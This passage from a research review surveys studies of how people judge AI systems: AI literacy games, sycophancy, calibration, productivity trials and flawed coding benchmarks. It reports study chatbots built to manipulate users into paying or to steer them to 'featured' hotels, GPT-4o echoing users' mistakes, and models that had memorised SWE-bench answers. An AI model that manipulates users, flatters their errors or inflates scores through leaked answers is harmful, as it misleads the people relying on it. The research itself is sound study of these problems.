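A longer and more active lesson had a clearer effect on behaviour. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player takes the role of a large language model in training. The game has three stages, which follow the usual training of a chatbot:

1. In pre-training, the player predicts the next token of a text.
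2. In supervised fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating example answers.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the player sees two acceptable answers and picks the one that a "reward model" scores higher.

A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the number that training is supposed to reduce, and a short explanation follows each question.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 141 American adults to play LLMimic and 133 to watch a video on the history of AI. The LLMimic group then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for the video group, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. The largest gain was on being able to explain how AI is trained, which is what the game teaches. But players also rated themselves higher on choosing tools to program an AI, although the game involves no programming, only choosing between outputs, so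 some of the gain may just be confidence. The LLMimic group also did better on the only questions with right answers, two multiple-choice items that served as a check on the lesson.

Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped participants book a hotel in New York and pushed certain hotels by marking them "featured".

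| What the chatbot wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32% | 26% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three combined | 59% | 48% |

With the three scenarios combined, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the LLMimic group (95% confidence interval 4% to 65% lower, p = 0.045). No scenario showed a significant effect on its own, which is unsurprising with only 76 to 106 people in each. Unlike the literacy scores, this is a behavioural result, but only barely, because participants knew that nobody would take their money and Fan and colleagues asked them to act as if the payments were real.

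Resisting persuasion improves decisions only if people resist the right things. LLMimic reduced the share of people who donated to the charity by about as many percentage points as the share who paid the chatbot with no cause. If we count a donation to the charity as a hit and a payment to the other chatbot as a false alarm, d′ is 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic, while the threshold for paying rises from −0.12 to +0.07. The comparison is crude because different people met each chatbot and declining to give to charity isn't a mistake. Still, it looks like the Estonian result, in which people refused more often but were no better at telling the cases apart. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate.

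They still see some signs of discernment. Among participants who paid, the LLMimic group gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, and the amounts varied so much that both differences could easily be due to chance.

The LLMimic group also rated the hotel chatbot higher on "truthfulness" and "social responsibility", but these labels are misleading. The first item measured whether participants felt they had enough information to make an informed decision, and the second measured their general attitude to using AI for persuasion. A more favourable view of AI persuasion is questionable evidence of discernment, especially when the chatbot was steering people towards certain hotels.

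It's also unclear which part of the game made people harder to persuade. Self-rated AI literacy did not predict who was persuaded (p = 0.72), and neither did trust in AI, which fell by similar amounts in both groups. The material on persuasion is a plausible explanation. Players saw examples of manipulative dialogue, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. The history video was not designed to cover any of this. LLMimic may therefore have worked mainly by warning people that chatbots try to persuade them, in which case a two-minute warning might work as well as a simulation of model training. Fan and colleagues suggest a more closely matched control group for future studies, which would help settle this.

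### Better questions and better evidence

Teaching people how to question a chatbot could help them even if they can't judge its answers, because better questions might produce better answers. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this approach with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. The aim was to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

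Participants did four tasks in which they ranked items for an imagined survival situation. In each task they made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. Koyuturk and colleagues scored the rankings by how closely the top six places matched an expert's, with more weight on the highest places.

After two tasks, all 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned five general rules for clear prompts from a second video. The other 32 learned five ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking explicitly for criticism and requesting evidence.

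GPT-4o's advice depended heavily on people's first rankings. On average, about two of the six items in a person's first ranking were not in the expert's top six, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations. So people with worse first rankings, who most needed good advice, got worse advice.

Compared with the general training, the training against sycophancy reduced by 74% the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. But GPT-4o repeated the wrong items themselves about as often in both groups (p = 0.71). Final rankings were no more accurate after training than before, and no more accurate in one group than in the other. With only sixty people, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and because both groups had some training, it can't show how an untrained group would have done.

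Universities and employers often recommend requesting evidence, one of the strategies in the second video, but evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with advice from a language model that cited sources. They also rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

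When no source seemed to support the answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time, and physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time. When at least one source seemed to support it, adoption of correct advice rose to 77% and resistance to incorrect advice fell to 35%. The physicians became far more willing to change their minds (the signal detection threshold fell from 0.91 to −0.56) and probably less discriminating about when to do so (d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.35).

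This study did not test teaching or randomly assign the supporting sources. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. But the study suggests that a lesson on checking sources should teach people to ask whether a source is right and applies to the case at hand, since a source can support a wrong answer.

### Learning where a model fails

If general warnings mostly raise the threshold, more specific knowledge might improve discrimination. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied lessons about the kinds of question that a particular model tends to get wrong. They use two quantities to decide whether a kind of question is worth teaching:

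coverage = the model's errors on this kind of question ÷ all its errors

error ratio = its errors on this kind of question ÷ its right answers on this kind of question

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 100 wrong. Ninety of the problems are about geometry, and it gets 30 of those wrong. Geometry then has a coverage of 30% (30 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (30 wrong answers to 60 right ones). Stringham and colleagues use 0.5 as their cut-off for a pattern worth teaching.

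Even at that cut-off, the model is right about two thirds of the time. A person who stops using it for geometry avoids 30 wrong answers but gives up 60 right ones. Stopping only makes sense if the person, or some other source, would get more than two thirds of the problems right. In medicine, a warning might be worthwhile at a much lower error ratio, but as a reason to check the answer more carefully, not to ignore it.

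The method also becomes less useful as models improve. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five kinds of problem above the cut-off, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still be unprepared for almost nine tenths of its mistakes. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, but people would have to relearn them for each new model.

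Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can learn such patterns. They recruited 20 people, mostly through their own circle of doctoral students and friends, after a pilot with paid online workers produced mostly unreliable responses. Participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, and said for each whether they would use the AI. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. The session took at most 75 minutes.

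Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice.

The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy in predicting how the model would do rose from 13% to 87% on questions of general fact and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. This over-application is a more specific version of the problem that general warnings have.

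An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had less encouraging results. Teaching people a model's failure patterns made them more accurate when they classified images with help from an image-recognition model, but not when they answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Stringham and colleagues set out to explain these results and offer two reasons. The automatically generated descriptions of the patterns were often imprecise, and accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a person can correctly decide not to trust the AI and still not know the answer.

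The second explanation seems stronger, since Stringham and colleagues' participants learned from the same imprecise descriptions and still improved at predicting failures. It also fits the results for the Estonian pupils, who usually got the puzzle wrong even after correctly rejecting ChatGPT's answer. But it limits what this kind of teaching can achieve, because knowing when an AI system is likely to be wrong improves decisions only for people who have another source of answers, such as their own expertise, a colleague or a reference book.

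### Practice with feedback

People could also learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by using it and finding out each time whether it was right. None of the trials above gave participants this feedback while they were deciding whether to follow the AI, and it is rare in the wider literature. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session with about 30 decisions and no practice. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision.

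Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI did together against how well the better of the two did alone. The pair did 0.17 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.12 better with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative.

The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained how it had reached a particular answer. Such an explanation differs from a lesson on how AI works.

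| Explanations from the AI | Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback on right answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback on right answers | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Explanations may make an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, much as citations seemed to do for the physicians, while feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. No study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. However, the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues controlled, one at a time, for the other study characteristics that the original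 review had considered.

Feedback is also easier to provide in an experiment than in ordinary life. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a chatbot's code runs, but someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not find out for thirty years whether the advice was good, and may never find out how a different choice would have turned out. Frequent use of AI could therefore teach people a lot about it in some fields and almost nothing in others.

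Practice can also teach people how confident to be. The white-blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, where cautious probabilities from an AI system improved novices' calibration and confident ones did not, had three stages. Participants judged 100 cells and saw the truth after each, then judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each, and finally judged new cells with no help. The researchers described each group's errors with the equation

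log-odds(actual frequency) = α × log-odds(stated probability) + β

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration means that α is 1 and β is 0, and an α below 1 means that people's probabilities are too extreme. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore β, which was small, this means that cells they called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 65% of the time at first and about 77% of the time at the end.

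The confident probabilities matched the AI's accuracy much better, but α barely changed for the people who saw them. The AI was rarely wrong, so probabilities that accurately reflected its certainty were mostly close to 0 or 1. Novices already gave far too many answers close to 0 or 1, and seeing an expert system do the same did not correct this.

The cautious display might also have taught people which cells were hard to classify. To test this, the researchers removed any uniform overconfidence from each person's probabilities and checked whether the adjusted judgements had become more informative. They had improved only slightly, and no more in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw plain labels. So people had learned to be more cautious in general, which would make an underconfident person's judgements worse.

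The novices took the final test minutes after the practice and without the AI. The experiment therefore does not show whether the caution lasts or whether it would help people decide when to take an AI system's advice.

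## How people work out what an AI system can do, and where they go wrong

In everyday use, people see a chatbot do a few things well or badly, form an opinion of how good it is, and guess whether it can do the next thing they need. That guess depends on how they think success at one task relates to success at another, and most people seem to assume the tasks are related in the same way as they are for humans.

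### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Inferring ability from the difficulty of tasks works well with people. Someone who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly add two fractions, and someone who can't add fractions probably can't solve the equation. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) presents a two-part model of this habit.

The first part works like the model of test answers used for GLAT, with one level of ability for each person in a field such as maths and one level of difficulty for each task. Solving a hard problem is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The second part is what Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection, which means assuming that whatever is difficult for people is difficult for AI too:

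perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

A λ of 1 means the person judges entirely by how hard tasks are for humans, and a λ of 0 means the person knows which tasks are hard for the AI.

A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths, and expects these success rates:

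| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| If the chatbot is strong | 95% | 60% |
| If the chatbot is weak | 70% | 10% |

Before seeing any answers, the user expects the chatbot to solve 82.5% of easy problems and 35% of hard ones. The chatbot then solves a hard problem. A strong chatbot is six times as likely to solve one as a weak chatbot (60% against 10%), so the odds that it is strong become six to one, and the user now expects it to solve 91% of easy problems. Next it fails an easy problem. A weak chatbot is six times as likely to fail one as a strong chatbot (30% against 5%), so the odds return to even and the user again expects it to solve 82.5% of easy problems and 35% of hard ones.

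By the user's own assumptions, a chatbot should solve the hard problem and fail the easy one only 3% of the time. The model doesn't allow for a system whose failures are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, so the user can't take this unlikely result as a sign that the assumptions are wrong. Suppose the chatbot solves 80% of both kinds of problem. After seeing both results, the user is about right on the easy problems and far too pessimistic about the hard ones. Seeing only the hard success would have made the user too optimistic about the easy problems, and seeing only the easy failure would have led them to expect the chatbot to solve just 17% of the hard ones.

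Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an operations management exam from the MBA course at Wharton, an American business school, but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Some technical knowledge helps people interpret this failure. A language model receives text as tokens rather than letter by letter, so its trouble with counting letters is weak evidence about its grasp of business. But knowing about tokens would not have let anyone predict which other easy tasks ChatGPT would fail.

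### Predicting ChatGPT's maths

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. They defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

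They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but participants had a poor idea of where it would fail. They predicted about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. They were also overconfident, since 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

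As tasks got harder, people's predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for humans. This could mean that people partly allowed for the difference between humans and machines. Dreyfuss and Raux offer another explanation, that people treated ChatGPT as a human who is very good at maths. Among the most optimistic tenth of people predicting human performance, predictions fell at nearly the same rate as for ChatGPT. This comparison is only suggestive, because predictions that are high at every difficulty cannot fall steeply.

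In a second step, people learned whether ChatGPT had solved one particular problem and revised their prediction about another, hard one. The estimated slopes imply that success on a very hard problem raised predictions about 13 percentage points more than success on a very easy one, and that failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For this version of ChatGPT, the difficulty of the first problem should not have affected the revision in either case.

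People who know almost nothing about an AI system may be sensible to start by assuming that problems hard for humans are also hard for the system, as they have little else to go on. It matters more whether they drop this assumption once they have evidence. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions, each time choosing a human or an AI to do a blue or green problem and then seeing whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, and the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones.

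About half the participants saw the AI presented much as companies present chatbots, with a name, a typewriter effect and descriptions of what it "did". At the end, 34% of them chose the AI for both colours and 55% chose the best policy. The others saw a nameless "black box", and 15% of them chose the AI for both colours while 73% chose the best policy. Both differences are statistically significant, though the second only just (p = 0.046), and the groups were small. Still, this simple change in presentation seems to have helped participants tell when to rely on the AI, which the lessons in the previous section mostly failed to do.

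Using the AI for every problem was a fairly small mistake. On ten problems of each colour, the best policy would get 14.4 right on average, the AI alone 13.2, and humans alone 10.1. Dreyfuss and Raux picked success rates that would tempt people to overuse the AI. With these rates, a person who gave up on the AI after watching it fail blue problems would have got far fewer right than one who always used it.

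In their field experiment, people made that opposite mistake. Dewey, a chatbot on an American parenting website, sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of these failures. Half saw failures that a person might have made, and the others saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. For example, a chatbot could misread a question about which car seat to buy as one about where to install the seat or, more strangely, as one about baby food.

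The strange failures reduced people's belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the ordinary ones did. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, roughly 6 people and 15 people, so the result on actual use is fragile.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful. But the participants hadn't seen those answers. Someone who has seen only a few failures may reasonably worry more about a system that confuses car seats with baby food, since it could be confused about anything. So the experiment is clear evidence that people react to how human an error looks, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so.

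The finding about ChatGPT's maths is now out of date. A current model would probably solve nearly all of these school problems, leaving few failures to predict. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on harder tasks to find out whether people still expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for newer systems.

### Which answers change people's minds

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about what a language model can do, using 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

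For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one changed nobody's mind about how it would do on the other. An answer about a television comedy, for example, would hardly affect people's view of the model's arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so in predictable ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when a judgement would change. Given one case where people changed their minds and one where they didn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the previous answer was right.

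BERT also predicted more changes of mind after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This partly fits the Dreyfuss and Raux model. A wrong answer to a simple question about colours damages an AI system's reputation in chemistry, while a right answer does little to improve it.

Some of these generalisations were wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, answer an economics question about income and saving became more confident that it could do a sum with eight small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The model also correctly tracked which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. In this second case people relied on the similarity between the puzzles rather than on their difficulty, since both are equally hard for a person. The same inference would have been safe if they had been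 judging a person.

Mistakes like these can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn its limits, while users of the second see it handle advanced calculus and assume it can do all of maths. If users ask ten questions in each of these three areas that they expect their model to handle, the first model gets 10 right and none wrong, and the second gets 20 right and 10 wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

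To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched eight real models:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user who relies on the model only when at least 50% sure has an α of 1, and a user who insists on 99% has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the score over many questions and rescaled it so that 1 is the best possible.

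| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models with the user who tolerated mistakes and last with the cautious user. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because they give people false confidence.

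The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With an α of 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it about a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca's 0.392 means about 61%. The rescaling also removes the advantage of failing fewer questions, so a cautious user might still have received fewer harmful answers from GPT-4. In addition, the beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would have thought, for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The table does show that a belief of around 60% in wrong answers is common for both good and bad models.

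*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They were particularly slow to learn where the AI was strong and where it was weak.

### A quiz about GPT-4

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, suspected that many people who spoke confidently about what language models could never do didn't know what existing models could do. His online quiz, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), lets people check their knowledge by estimating the probability that GPT-4 solved each of 28 tasks, including a tic-tac-toe move, a Wordle puzzle, a restaurant bill and an integral. The quiz covers GPT-4 as it was at launch in March 2023, and Carlini warns that newer models are likely to behave very differently.

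He scores the answers by log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to what happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, but log loss penalizes misplaced certainty much more. A player who says 50% scores 0.69 whatever happens, while one who gives the true outcome a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9.

On Carlini's results page, the average loss of other players is above 0.69, the loss from answering 50%, on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions are the questions about the capital of France and the integral. The average loss over all the questions is 1.40, so the typical player would have done much better by leaving every answer at 50%.

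This result is less bad than it sounds. The scoring penalises confident wrong answers so heavily that an average of 1.4 could arise if 80% of players were certain and right and the other 20% were certain and wrong. The players may therefore have known quite a lot about GPT-4 but been overconfident. Carlini also wanted questions that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses, so the quiz is harder than a random sample of everyday requests. The averages are good evidence that players were too sure of their answers, but they do not show whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4. The players were visitors to a machine-learning researcher's website, and many of them probably knew more about language models than the general public did.

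### Time and effort

People who correctly predict that a chatbot can do a task may still misjudge whether using it is worthwhile. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,691 American adults. The experiments used 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short product review. The AI was GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

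In the first study, one group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and another did the tasks with the chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, and the second used it on 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Hardly anyone in the first group said they would want AI to name the colour made by mixing black and white, but a substantial minority of the second group consulted the chatbot on questions that simple.

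Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But their first group stated a preference, which isn't quite a forecast, and the researchers counted anyone who typed a single prompt as using AI, including people who were curious or only checking an answer. Putting a chat window directly under the answer box also encourages people to use it. The gap between stated preference and actual use is probably too large for these features to explain fully, but people might have predicted their use more accurately if asked directly how often they would use such a window.

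The second study compared predicted and actual time, again in largely separate groups.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (seven-point scale) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

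People accurately predicted how long they would take on their own, but their estimates of how long they would take with AI were off by a factor of two. They seem to have forgotten the time needed to prompt the AI and deal with its response. Prompting took 49 seconds on average, even though 41% of the prompts were copied and pasted, and dealing with the response took another 38 seconds. On the easier tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it. People made a different error about effort, judging the effort of using AI accurately but expecting the tasks to be more tiring without AI than they were.

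AI made the tasks feel easier, but by less than people expected, and it saved hardly any time. The comparison slightly understates AI's benefit, because Yu and colleagues removed wrong and poor answers before comparing times, and about twice as many of these came from people working alone (4.7% against 2.3%). All the tasks took less than five minutes without help, so the results don't show whether people also overestimate the time AI saves on jobs that take hours.

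Yu and colleagues' third study tested whether using AI corrects the mistake. The 592 participants began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do without it (a shift of 0.34 on a seven-point scale), although working alone was faster. Their judgement of effort did not change significantly. People who had started alone did not use AI less than the questionnaire group.

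Using AI therefore made the error about time slightly worse. This is not very surprising, since the participants saw no clock and never did the same task both with and without AI, so they got no feedback on how AI affected the time they took. Part of the carry-over could also be inertia, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The whole experiment took place in one session, and two tasks were not enough for participants to notice when AI slowed them down. People who use AI for months may eventually notice which tasks it slows down.

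### Experienced programmers

Skilled people should be harder to fool when they work on familiar tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers who maintain large, established open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for an average of five years and had moderate experience with AI. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

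Becker and colleagues found that using AI increased the time programmers took to complete tasks by 19%. The programmers had expected AI to reduce that time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The outside experts Becker and colleagues consulted were even further off than the programmers. Economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. Knowing how AI works gave the researchers no visible advantage over the economists or the programmers. A single question with a single outcome is weak evidence about who forecasts better in general, but all three groups were wrong by a lot in the same direction.

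The slowdown itself is uncertain. Domenic Denicola, a programmer who took part with the jsdom project, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% longer. The true effect could have been close to zero, but it is very unlikely to have been the 20% saving that the programmers believed in. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

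The programmers' mistake after the trial is harder to explain than their mistake before it, because by then they had done the work. Like the participants in Yu and colleagues' third study, they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long each task would have taken the other way. AI may also have made the work feel easier, and people may mistake ease for speed. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that AI reduced effort much more than time, but no one has tested this explanation on these programmers.

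The 2025 result also can't be applied to current tools. METR (2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer AI and more programmers. AI seemed to cut the time tasks took by 18% among programmers returning from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

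Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. If she leaves those four out of the experiment, it will show no benefit from AI. This selection probably makes AI look less helpful than it is, and METR thinks that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It is also hard to tell how much time each task took when programmers run several AI agents at once.

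METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, so that more participants follow the rules. It also plans to use questionnaires and records of real work. For example, roughly 4% of code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, come from the AI tool Claude Code. Such records measure how much people use AI but not how long the work would have taken without it. The questionnaires may be unreliable, since the programmers' own estimates in the first trial were far from the measured times.

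Skilled professionals in other fields have also misjudged what AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Professional skill makes it easier to notice a wrong answer, but it doesn't seem to help people predict whether the AI will help.

### Fluent answers

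People often can't tell whether an AI system's answer is correct, so they judge it by how it reads. This works fairly well with human advisers, because someone who knows nothing about a subject finds it hard to write two clear, detailed pages on it. A language model can do that for almost any subject, including ones it gets wrong, so good prose from a model is much weaker evidence that the content is correct. Length can mislead in the same way, because a longer answer looks more knowledgeable but also contains more statements to check.

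In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to list the steps for organising events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. Some participants could read a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the plan. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see it.

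Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. Those who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was so wordy, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Participants in the first study had been told that AI systems can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. They had also been promised $10 for the most complete plan in each scenario.

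Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, since the plans were more detailed. Colombatto and colleagues also did not compare fluent advice with clumsy advice, or report the effect of long advice against short, so people may have become more confident simply because they had received help. The missing step is more revealing, because a careful reader can at least question a false statement but will notice an omission only if they already know what a complete plan should contain. This also makes it easy for people to overestimate their own scores when using ChatGPT, as those solving law-school logic problems did, because an answer that reads as finished gives them little reason to look for errors.

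## How a result becomes an overstated announcement

An announcement can mislead even when every figure in it is accurate, if it leaves out a detail readers need to interpret those figures. That detail may concern the test questions, the software around the model, the people the model was compared with, or how much of the work humans did. This can happen without fraud. In several of the cases below, the company published the missing detail itself, but in a place where few readers would look.

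### The test questions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to report coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove flawed problems from an older set.

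By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One problem is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a good solution that uses another name fails. Another problem describes one bug in a maths function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

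The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those 82 without a lucky guess, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit. The audit left out 362 problems, which may also have flaws.

Leaked answers make models look better than they are, which is the opposite effect of flawed tests like these. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a note that the parameter had probably appeared in a particular version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original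 fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

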